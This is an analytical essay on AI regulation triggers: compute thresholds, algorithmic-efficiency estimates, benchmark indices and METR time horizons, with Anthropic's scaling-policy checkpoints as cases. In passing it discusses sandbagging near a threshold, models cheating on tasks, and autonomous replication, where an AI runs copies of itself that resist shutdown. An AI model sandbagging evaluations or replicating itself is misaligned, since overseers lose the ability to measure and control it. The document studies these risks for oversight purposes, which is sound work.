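GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The table starts from a capability that required exactly 10^25 operations in 2023 and applies three published estimates of r.

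| Yearly fall in compute needed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 |

The lowest rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected data on how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection. They then fitted an equation in which a model's error falls as its parameters and training data increase, and each passing year has the same effect as having more of both. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, a year.

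The study's 95% interval for the halving time ran from about 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor between 5.3 and 1.8. It covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the reasoning methods behind GPT-5. It also assumes, falsely, that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

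The middle rate comes from the benchmark scale that showed GPT-5's lead. Ho and colleagues used this equation:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same methods for every model size within a family, so compute explained most of the difference in capability between them. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

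The estimate of k comes from only twelve models. The first two Llama families give yearly factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also excluded distilled models to isolate the effect of the final training run. That is reasonable for studying methods, but a regulator worried about copies that take little compute to train would want those models included.

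Scher did include them. For each of several score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the models that had reached that level with record-low compute and measured how fast the record fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a 16-fold drop per year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was nearly 60-fold.

The method is sensitive to outliers. It estimated that the compute needed to reach one score level fell 30,000-fold per year. Epoch AI describes a similar result in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute, which works out to 5^12, or 244 million-fold per year. A commenter on Scher's post objected that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of their compute to inference. But the commenter agreed that 3-fold per year was too low, and predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the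 next year at one score level. Scher predicted 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

His data also allow a more direct check of the EU's threshold. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index, and the compute needed to score at least 20 fell by a factor of about 8.6 a year until July 2025. If that rate lasted for three years, a model at that level would need about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/600 of the threshold. The rate is uncertain because it comes from only eight record-setting models, but it lies between the middle and highest rates in the table.

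Epoch AI's essay, whose author also worked on the two papers by Ho and colleagues, gives a guess of about 10-fold per year for the overall rate, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Even at 2-fold per year, a capability that took 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would take an eighth as many in 2026. The estimates of speed differ widely, but they leave little doubt that a fixed compute threshold stops catching capabilities it once caught.

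This matters for safety only if those capabilities are dangerous. If GPT-4-level models do little serious harm, a regulator loses very little when they fall below the compute threshold. The main concern is how long models with more dangerous capabilities would stay above it.

### The first dangerous model and its copies

Falling costs help the largest developers too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of better chips and methods. More people can afford to train a model with a given capability (the "access effect"), and anyone with a given budget can train a better model than before (the "performance effect"). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover a new capability first, and smaller groups reproduce it later.

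If dangerous capabilities follow this pattern, a compute threshold can catch the first model with a dangerous capability but miss later models that match it with less compute. This is a good argument for using compute as a catch-all, because an unnamed danger would first appear in a model that regulators were already examining. Someone would still have to find the danger, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available. They also expect exceptions among specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, needed only about 10^20 operations to train.

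Some evidence suggests that large developers benefit more from better methods than small ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older kind of network. Epoch AI reports that in these experiments the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, but that figure deserves little weight because no experiment went above 10^18. If the pattern holds, a developer with a small budget gains much less from the same invention.

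Distillation also favours the largest developers at first, since a student model needs a teacher model to learn from. It reduces the compute needed for an existing capability, but it does not let a developer go beyond the best model already available.

GPT-5 is a problem for the argument because OpenAI reached a new level of capability without using its largest training run. A threshold set just below GPT-4.5's compute could have missed it. The threshold needs to be well below the compute used in the largest runs to catch the first model with a new danger.

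The efficiency estimates give a rough idea of how long a lower threshold would keep covering models with a certain dangerous ability. Suppose the first model with that ability takes 10^26 operations to train. If training efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, it would take about 25 months before someone could reproduce the ability with 10^25 operations and stay under the EU's threshold. It would take 15 months at a factor of 6, 10 months at 16, and less than 7 months at 60.

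Models that anyone can download shorten the delay, because people can use them without training anything. Scher's data suggest that they can be close behind private ones. xAI's Grok 4 scored 65 on his index in July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose weights are public, scored 65.9 less than three months later. Training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU's threshold. The true lag behind the leading company was probably longer, because the data exclude many private models whose compute nobody can estimate well. Similar benchmark scores also don't establish that the two models were equally good at anything dangerous.

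Copies may not need to match the leading models to cause harm. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examines models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which increasingly run on cheap hardware. It concludes that harmful campaigns need only modest compute, which complicates safety rules designed around large models.

Barnett gives two conditions for a training threshold to work:

- developers need large, monitored clusters to train advanced models;
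- models below the threshold are not dangerous.

Better methods weaken both conditions over time. Barnett considers a much stricter system than the EU's, in which governments would ban all training above the threshold and restrict research that made the threshold less effective. One dangerous model below the threshold could defeat the purpose of such a ban. The AI Act's threshold only triggers duties, so it can still be useful after the second condition fails.

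Once regulators have found a danger in the first model, they can add it to a domain list and require tests for it in smaller models, whatever their compute. The catch-all has to work only once for each danger, provided that the first developer's tests find it and the developer reports it. If the tests miss it, cheaper copies will spread and neither the list nor the threshold will catch them.

### Effective compute as a repair

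A regulator or company could try to correct the compute count by using effective compute, which adjusts for improvements in training methods. Anthropic's 2024–2025 policy used this approach, calling for a full assessment when a model's effective compute had risen fourfold since the last assessment or when six months of other improvements had accumulated.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute at the frontier grows about tenfold each year. Chips become about 1.5 times as cost-effective, investment grows 2.5-fold and methods improve threefold, for a combined factor of 11.25, which the paper rounds down. At tenfold growth, a developer would reach Anthropic's fourfold mark after about seven months. If methods improved sixfold a year instead, it would take about five months.

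Effective compute would probably have correctly triggered an assessment of GPT-5, even though raw compute went down. In Ho and colleagues' equation, GPT-5's lead of 0.56 points corresponds to a 28-fold increase in compute, since e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168) is about 28. The figure ranges from 16 to 106 depending on which Llama family is used to estimate k (0.168 here), but even the lowest value is far above the fourfold increase that requires an assessment.

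However, that calculation uses GPT-5's benchmark scores, so nobody could have done it before training, when a compute threshold is most useful. To predict effective compute in advance, a developer has to assume a rate of improvement, and the plausible rates differ too much to give a consistent answer. If a company trained a new model with the same compute a year later, assuming a yearly factor of 2 would put the model below the fourfold mark, while assuming a factor of 50 would put it far above. The company could choose an estimate that suited its schedule without saying anything obviously false.

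Improvements after pre-training are even harder to estimate. Anthropic's policy assumed they multiply effective compute by 3 each year, a figure Epoch AI describes as informal, with no reasoning behind it. At that rate, six months of improvements would multiply effective compute by only about 1.7, so the six-month rule would have required an assessment long before the fourfold rule did. The six-month rule was also more practical because it depended only on elapsed time.

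A distilled model can also seem to have very high algorithmic efficiency because the calculation leaves out its teacher model's compute. If efficiency depends on the size of the training run, no single multiplier is correct for both small and large models.

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 refers to "significantly more capable" models and no longer uses the fourfold rule. The new wording can cover gains from reasoning, distillation or tools without converting them all into one compute figure. It also gives Anthropic more discretion over when an assessment is due, and outsiders have no number to check.

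## A benchmark index proposed to the European Commission

Working out a model's effective compute accurately requires testing the model first, so a regulator who has the test scores could use them directly instead of compute. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out how the European Commission might do this. It is one of the six expert reports that the Commission announced in October 2025. It was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but does not represent the Commission's position.

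The proposed index is meant to identify models with "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Hobbhahn and colleagues would combine a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number and compare it with the number for a reference model that the regulator chooses.

### How to turn several scores into one

They use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that separates the models most. The last column of this invented table shows the result for four models and three benchmarks.

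| Model | Science | Maths | Coding | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 50% | −2.32 |
| B | 50% | 60% | 60% | −0.29 |
| C | 60% | 40% | 80% | 0.77 |
| D | 70% | 80% | 70% | 1.83 |

The calculation has three steps.

1. Put the benchmarks on the same scale. For each score, subtract the benchmark's average and divide by its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). The science scores have an average of 55 and a standard deviation of about 11.2, so D's 70% becomes 1.34.
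2. Find the weights that spread the models out most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise anyone could increase the spread just by making every weight bigger. Here the weights are 0.64 for science and 0.54 each for maths and coding. Science gets the most weight because it has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the others, while maths and coding have a correlation of only 0.4 with each other.
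3. Add up the weighted scores. For D, this is 0.64 × 1.34 + 0.54 × 1.34 + 0.54 × 0.45, or about 1.8.

The overall score accounts for 78% of the total variance in the table. The method can then produce a second weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the overall score. Here, that sum is maths minus coding, and it accounts for another 20%.

D has the highest overall score, but C is the best at coding. If the danger came from coding, a threshold at 1 would catch D and miss C.

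### The benchmarks, the weights and the line

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six benchmarks. Their worked example uses the first four, with results from 33 models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Best score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects, with ten options per question | 2.60 | 81.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 3.27 | 71.7% |
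| MATH level 5 | The hardest problems in the MATH benchmark | 2.30 | 95.2% |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 | 97.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | Work on real software, using tools | – | – |
| MLE-bench (the "lite" version) | Machine-learning engineering | – | – |

The weights apply to raw scores, so they look more uneven than they are. Once the benchmarks are on the same scale, each contributes about a quarter of the total. With scores written as fractions, the formula is:

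**score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25**

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four benchmarks. Its overall score is 0.99, or 0.98 with the rounded weights above. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o's overall score as an example threshold, and nine of the 33 models reached it, including GPT-4o. They call the choice arbitrary and leave the actual threshold to the regulator. By July 2025 they thought the score of OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic.

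Even this rough version classifies some models differently from the EU's compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the best-known model that the threshold misses, took about a third of the threshold compute to train but scored 1.83, so it would count as having high-impact capabilities. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly four times the threshold compute and scored only 0.52, so the index would free it from the strictest duties.

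The first component explains 69% of the variance in the example, the second 18% and the third 6%. Combining the four scores into one therefore loses nearly a third of the variance.

Some of the data are wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. A failed run like this makes a model look weak, so this kind of error tends to make the index miss capable models. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out the DeepSeek-R1 error and warn that there may be others. Llama 2 7B is probably one, since the table lists this small model at 73.3% on the hardest maths problems, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers present their example index as a proof of concept, and a legal test would need much more careful measurements.

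To keep costs down, developers would run the benchmarks in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no more tests. The next stage would use GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with example minimums of 40% and 45%, and developers would run the remaining benchmarks only on models that passed. This works for finding the most capable models overall, but a model with poor general knowledge and one dangerous skill could be screened out before anyone tested that skill.

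### How stable the score is

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how much the ranking changed when they removed benchmarks. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Removing any one benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, and removing two gave 0.80 to 0.88. They concluded that the method was robust enough for practical purposes.

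A threshold depends on the order of the models close to it, which can change even when the overall ranking is stable. The 33 models form 528 pairs, and a tau of 0.91 means that about 23 pairs swap order. Swaps are most likely between models with similar scores. For example, Mistral Large missed the GPT-4o line by 0.05, and would have crossed it with 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA Diamond.

Small margins also tempt developers to sandbag, or deliberately score low on a test. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a low score would hurt a developer's reputation, since companies advertise their models with these benchmarks. They would also ban training on the test questions, allow regulators to use hidden questions, and let a regulator's higher result override the developer's. Reputation matters less near the threshold, where losing a point or two would be enough to keep a model below it.

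Hobbhahn and colleagues state that the score measures only capability, and they do not claim it is a suitable way to decide which models pose systemic risk. They add that nobody has fully shown what the main component means, that this component depends on which models and benchmarks go into the table, and that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological abilities. They recommend that any policy based on the index let regulators replace it when something better appears.

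### Benchmarks near their ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer separate them. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose dropping a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling, and reviewing the benchmarks and threshold every six months.

Three of the four benchmarks in the example now have little room left:

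- HumanEval was probably saturated by May 2025, as they acknowledged themselves.
- On MATH level 5, OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 95.2% in their own table.
- On MMLU-Pro, Tech Jack Solutions reports scores of 89.87% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 90.10% for Gemini 3 Pro, too close to tell the two apart.

GPQA Diamond showed the same trend. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best scores had risen from about 75% to 85% since December 2024.

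MMLU-Pro also shows a weakness in the one-point rule. Scores near 90% are ten points below a perfect score, so the rule would keep the benchmark even though it hardly separates the best models. Regulators could fix this by setting a lower ceiling, which the proposal permits to allow for badly labelled questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped MMLU-Pro from its own index in January 2026. The top score fell from 73 to 50 with the new set of tests, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. By November, the leading model scored 65 on the index as it then stood, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

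Replacing a benchmark can also change what a score means. If regulators replace an easy coding test with a harder one and recalculate the weights, last year's 0.99 and this year's 0.99 represent different levels of ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) keeps the scale fixed by working with individual questions. It treats a question as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answer it correctly, then estimates ability from the remaining questions while holding their difficulty constant.

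OpenAI has suggested a measure that does not use question sets. *AI #197*, a December 2026 newsletter by thezvi, reports that the company published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and a base model has had no post-training. This measure would therefore leave out the reasoning training that helped GPT-5 overtake GPT-4.5.

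### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known public index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. It uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed for comparing models that have not taken the same tests:

**expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. A model with a capability of 2.5 should score 73%, and one with 3 should score 88%. At capabilities of 4 and 5, the expected scores are 98.2% and 99.8%, so the benchmark can barely distinguish two models that are one unit apart in capability.

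A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models link them. When a benchmark is saturated, Epoch AI can add a harder one and keep the old results, which is an advantage over a fixed set of four or six benchmarks.

The index's units have no natural meaning. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to those two. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, because an index without real-world units can combine many benchmarks but is harder to interpret. A regulator who set a threshold at 160 would have trouble explaining what a model with that score can do.

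The index would also be awkward as a legal threshold because new data can change old scores. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together, so a model's score may change slightly even if nobody has retested it. A model just below a threshold could cross it because of other models' results. Regulators could prevent this by freezing each model's score on a set date, but they would have to decide that in advance.

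The top model on the index also changes quickly. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, reports that it changed 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. At that pace, the top model would change three or four times between the six-monthly updates that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect a sudden increase in the pace of progress, which might itself be a useful trigger. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also detected an increase in 38% of the simulations that had none. They therefore suggest using it only to flag a possible acceleration for further investigation.

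At least one developer, Anthropic, already uses a version of the index in its safety evaluations. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's scores are not comparable with the public ones, so outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold on Anthropic's scale.

### METR's template for smaller developers

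METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for companies whose models are well behind the best. It combines a general capability threshold with two other checks. The company can treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk, without expensive testing, only if all three of these hold:

- The model scores below a set level on every general benchmark. The examples are MMLU, SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH and HumanEval.
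- It scores below a set level on every one of a few cheap hazard tests. These cover laboratory work, finding flaws in software, and programming or machine-learning engineering.
- The company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

The company sets the levels itself. METR suggests setting the general levels safely below the best scores of early 2024 and the hazard levels well below the scores of human experts. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%. If a model fails any of the three conditions, the company has to run a full evaluation and may have to add safeguards or stop development.

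METR's template supplements a general capability score with simple hazard tests, which implies that a model can be dangerous even when its general score is low. It also includes a rule about training data, which suggests that the hazard tests may miss a model trained for biology. METR says that simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities".

Under METR's rule, one high score is enough to trigger a full evaluation, so a model that is good only at programming will get one. In the European proposal, a model has to pass each stage and then reach a high enough weighted total, so weak results can cancel out a strong one. METR's rule will produce more false alarms and fewer misses, which suits a filter.

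METR's general threshold is only a limited catch-all, because the full evaluation tests for hazards that the company has named. The template leaves space for others but does not require the company to look for them.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion report for the Commission by a researcher who co-wrote the European proposal, similarly argues that high capability does not always mean high risk and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. It recommends adding safety benchmarks as a second trigger. To save money, it would give the more demanding safety tests only to models that pass a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk uses. The second trigger would then miss some dangerous models below the threshold, which it is meant to catch, unless their developers declare a high-risk use.

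### Whether general scores follow hazards

*Safetywashing* (2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the link between general capability and safety, though it is now more than two years old. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether "safety" benchmarks measured anything apart from capability. If not, a company could present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety. Their results also show which hazards rose with general capability among the models of that time.

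The researchers calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 capability benchmarks, using the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variance. They then compared the models' rankings on this score and on each safety benchmark using Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. They arranged the safety scores so that higher meant safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse.

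| Safety benchmark | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge: biology | −0.875 |
| Weapons knowledge: hacking | −0.860 |
| Weapons knowledge: chemistry | −0.811 |
| Sycophancy (repeating the answer a user prefers) | −0.668 |
| Bias: BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.373 |
| Bias: CrowS-Pairs | 0.285 |
| Bias: Discrim-Eval | 0.332 |
| Calibration: root mean squared error | 0.201 |
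| Calibration: Brier score | 0.955 |

Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The two calibration rows compare it with accuracy on MMLU instead of the general score.

The figures for weapons knowledge support the use of general triggers. A regulator in 2024 who knew only a model's general score could have made a good guess at how well it would answer questions about dangerous biology. But the weapons benchmark and several of the capability benchmarks all test knowledge, so some of the agreement may come from that similarity. Helping someone make a weapon also takes much more than knowing relevant facts.

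For the 21 models with known or estimated training compute, compute alone correlated about as strongly with the biology score, at −0.911. On this evidence, an index was no better than compute as a guide to weapons knowledge, although that was before reasoning training weakened the link between compute and capability.

Sycophancy correlated less strongly with capability, and bias had almost no consistent correlation with it. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 0.4 in absolute value as low. A general trigger would therefore have been a fair guide to some harms but nearly useless for others.

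Nobody can know in advance which group an unlisted danger would belong to. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would correlate with capability. For example, two measures of calibration had correlations of 0.201 and 0.955. The higher figure is for the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy and so mostly measures how often a model is right. The claim that unlisted dangers will rise with general capability rests on the same kind of argument, and there is no test to check it against.

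### Why the link weakens among the strongest models

The weakest model listed in *Safetywashing* had half a billion parameters and a general score of −7.56, while the strongest scored 4.85. A correlation over such a wide range mostly reflects the difference between weak models and strong ones. Similarly, age predicts reading ability well among children aged five to fifteen, but not among those born in the same month. A regulator watching the frontier compares models of nearly the same strength.

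Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the relationship is a straight line and the scatter around it is the same everywhere, the correlation in a narrower group is:

**r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)**

Here r is the correlation in the full group, and u is the spread of capability in the narrower group divided by the spread in the full group. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the notable models they listed ranged from 1.40 for Claude 2 to 2.65 for GPT-5, so u is roughly 0.2 ÷ 1.25, or 0.16. If the correlation with some hazard were 0.875 across all the models, it would be only about 0.28 among the top ten. The general score would explain about 77% of the variation in the hazard across the full group, but only 8% among the top ten.

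This is an illustration, because the 0.875 comes from a different set of models and is a rank correlation. The effect is still real, and it also applies to evidence that different indices agree. *Messier* (2026) ranked 74 models using a separate collection of results from AI agents and found an order similar to Epoch AI's. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, found that two of its results kept the same direction under two alternative capability scales. Such checks support using an index to tell old models from new ones, but they are much weaker evidence about which of this month's five best models deserves the most concern.

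The problem is worst for a trigger set near the frontier and used to decide which models need stronger safeguards. A low threshold, such as METR's, only has to separate strong models from weak ones, so the relevant correlation is the one across a wide range of models.

### What the general score leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* later examined the differences that remain after the general score. It applied principal component analysis to the data behind Epoch AI's index, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and every weight listed for it was positive, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

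The second component was high for models that were good at working with tools and bad at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it and GPT-5 scored lowest, so the author named it "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant compared with random data. Ho and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern when they compared predicted and actual scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on a coding benchmark than its general score predicted, and several Claude models scored lower than predicted on a benchmark that uses images.

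One number could explain so much of the variation in benchmark scores for two reasons. In what the author calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on every task, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate but rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Scores would look much the same in either world. The author took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at maths.

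The value of a catch-all depends heavily on which of these is right. In the deep world, an unnamed danger would grow along with everything else, so a general index would give some warning of it. In the contingent world, a dangerous ability would grow only if developers trained for it or for something close to it. The index could then rise for years without any increase in the danger, or fail to rise as the danger grew. The author proposed testing which is right with an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for, but outsiders cannot tell what counts as unusual because they do not know what is in the training data.

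Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its own field. It now publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and hacking. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in maths and 155 overall, which does as well in maths as a typical model at 160 but less well elsewhere. A gap like this directly shows that a model's capabilities are uneven. For hacking, Epoch AI had to gather about fifteen specialist benchmarks, many of which are not in the general index.

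Epoch AI adjusts each domain index to the same level as the general index. The domain indices can therefore show that one model is unusually good at hacking for its overall ability, but not that models as a group are improving faster at hacking than at everything else. They also exist only for fields that already have tests, so they can make a domain list more precise but cannot reveal a danger missing from it.

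## METR's time horizon and Anthropic's 2–8 hour checkpoint

METR's time horizon is easier to explain than a score on a capability index, because it measures models in hours of human work. A limit of eight hours, for example, would be a full working day. Anthropic used a similar idea in its October 2024 safety policy, which included a checkpoint for software tasks that take 2–8 hours.

### How METR measures a horizon

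METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes three steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. If several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people who took one hour and four hours, that is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate.
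2. METR gives a model tools and has it attempt each task several times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, with the model's chance of success falling as tasks get longer.

The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)**

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance is one in two. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any probability p:

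**horizon at probability p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)**

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If the chance of success on a task of t minutes is 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ 289)^b), the 80% horizon implies that b is about 0.58. The model's chance of success on an 8-hour task is then 1 ÷ (1 + (480 ÷ 289)^0.58), or roughly 43%.

The curve is shallow, so Opus 4.5's chance of success falls gradually beyond its horizon of about five hours. The same calculation gives it a 33% chance on a 16-hour task. Those odds would frustrate a company that wants dependable work, but they might be enough for someone who needs a harmful task to succeed only once. Trying again does not always help, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results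 on the rest.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. METR explained that the old method penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figures for Opus 4.5 above come from the old method, so the real curve is probably somewhat steeper.

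### From a replication threshold to a checkpoint

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. An AI system replicates autonomously when it earns money and uses it to run copies of itself that people would struggle to shut down. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would not automatically have to apply those safeguards.

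Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. That threshold was close to a catch-all, because the company had attached safeguards to a general ability before it knew exactly what they were for. It later concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards and that the threshold would cause false alarms.

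A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that Anthropic had downgraded the threshold without explaining why. Anthropic did give a reason, but it amounts to a change of mind, and the policy's list of changes includes no evidence for it.

The 2025 version of the policy defines the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of advanced software tasks that would take an expert 2–8 hours. Anthropic considered this a step towards automated AI research and "other capabilities that may warrant similar attention", such as autonomous replication. By the time a model reached the checkpoint, the company would:

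- aim to meet, or nearly meet, its ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects model weights from thieves other than governments;
- share an update on its progress;
- begin testing for the full research threshold "and any additional risks".

In principle, these duties suit a catch-all trigger well because they combine security for model weights with a search that could find a danger missing from the list.

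### When a model reached the checkpoint

A task length is an incomplete threshold without a success rate. On its old curve, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 27 minutes at 80%, nearly 5 hours at 50% and about 52 hours at 20%. It could therefore be below the 2–8 hour range, inside it or far above it. (The 52-hour figure is only a projection, since METR has no tasks that long.)

Anthropic's tests have used different success rates. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, another LessWrong post, discusses an early test with five tasks of 2–8 hours. A model had to pass at least half of them, and one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. If a model had a 10% chance on each attempt and the attempts were independent, it would have about a 65% chance of passing a task (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65).

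The later test was stricter. It required an average success rate above 50% on software problems from SWE-bench Verified that would probably take a person more than an hour. This table compares the results with METR's horizons for the same models.

| Model | Date | Problems solved in Anthropic's test | Pass mark | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 16.6 of 42 | Above 21 | 1 h 41 min |
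| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 18.4 of 42 | Above 21 | 1 h 54 min (old suite) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 21 of 45 | Above 22.5 | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.24 of 45 | Above 22.5 | 11 h 59 min |

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* calls this the "ASL-3 checkpoint", and Opus 4.1 stayed below it, as did the other three models. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a new model's test results.)

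METR's time horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while the score on Anthropic's test, which also covers long software work, hardly changed. Only the Opus 4.6 horizon comes from METR's corrected method, but correcting the Opus 4.5 figure too would probably make the jump larger. The two tests differ partly because Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a handful of machine-learning optimisation tasks in METR's suite.

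In May 2025, Anthropic had a second test for the checkpoint, a METR task in which the model removes near-duplicate lines from a file. The pass mark was success in 20% of attempts, and Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, or about 33%. Anthropic then treated the test as no longer useful for showing that a model was below the checkpoint. By November, only the SWE-bench test was left.

Anthropic seems never to have announced that a model had passed the checkpoint. In the Opus 4.5 system card, it still said it aimed to meet the three requirements by the time it reached the checkpoint. Three months later, in the Opus 4.6 card, it wrote that it had met them all. Anthropic evidently considered the checkpoint dealt with by February 2026, even though Opus 4.6 still scored just below the pass mark.

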